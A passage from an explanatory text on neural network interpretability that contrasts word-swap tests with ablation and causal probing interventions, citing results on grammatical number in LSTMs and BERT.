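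A network can make errors because it fails to use information that its states contain. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), LSTMs learned to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Their states often contained the information needed for the right suffix even when the network chose a wrong one.

### Changing the text or changing the network

Swapping a word shows what a unit responds to, and ablation shows whether the output depends on the unit, so neither test can replace the other. Ablation could not have exposed the mistake about the "level 4" units, because removing them would probably have made the next-character predictions worse whether the units tracked nesting or recognised the character 4. A unit in a translation encoder could pass the swap test perfectly, responding to every conjunction and nothing else, even if the decoder gave it no weight.

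A swap also leaves the network intact, so every activation is one that the network produces for some text. Ablation can put the network into a state that no text produces. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how much this matters, using BERT and subject–verb agreement. They compared methods that erase the subject's number from a hidden state with methods that switch it from singular to plural or back. Separate classifiers, trained on different sentences, then read the altered states and gave each method two scores between 0 and 1:

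- completeness, or how fully the change took effect
- selectivity, or how little it disturbed another property, here the number of a nearby noun (the term has a different meaning in control tasks)

The comparison is clearest for two methods that use the same classifiers, one that switches grammatical number and one that erases it. In the last layer, switching had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, while erasing had 0.33 and 0.78. Canby and colleagues think erasing does poorly because nothing in English corresponds to it. "Boy" can become "boys", but no noun has its number removed. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and its method of changing a property's value also reaches perfect completeness.

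An LSTM unit that is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones can be shifted towards its typical value for the other grammatical number, much as Antverg and Belinkov did with BERT. This keeps its activation within the normal range and tests whether the verb switches between singular and plural, which is more specific than a general drop in accuracy.

Luigi's design included a test that combines the two approaches. Sellam and colleagues proposed holding a unit at a chosen value, letting the network generate text, and running the hypothesis function on that text. For example, if a unit detects comments in C code, holding it high should make the network write comments. The test would check both what the unit represents and whether the network uses it, but the paper reports no results.

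Ablation can also miss a feature that several units encode redundantly, as Lakretz and colleagues saw with grammatical number in simple sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a general problem for causal methods, because large networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. The swap test is not affected in the same way because it measures each unit's own response, so all of the redundant units would pass.
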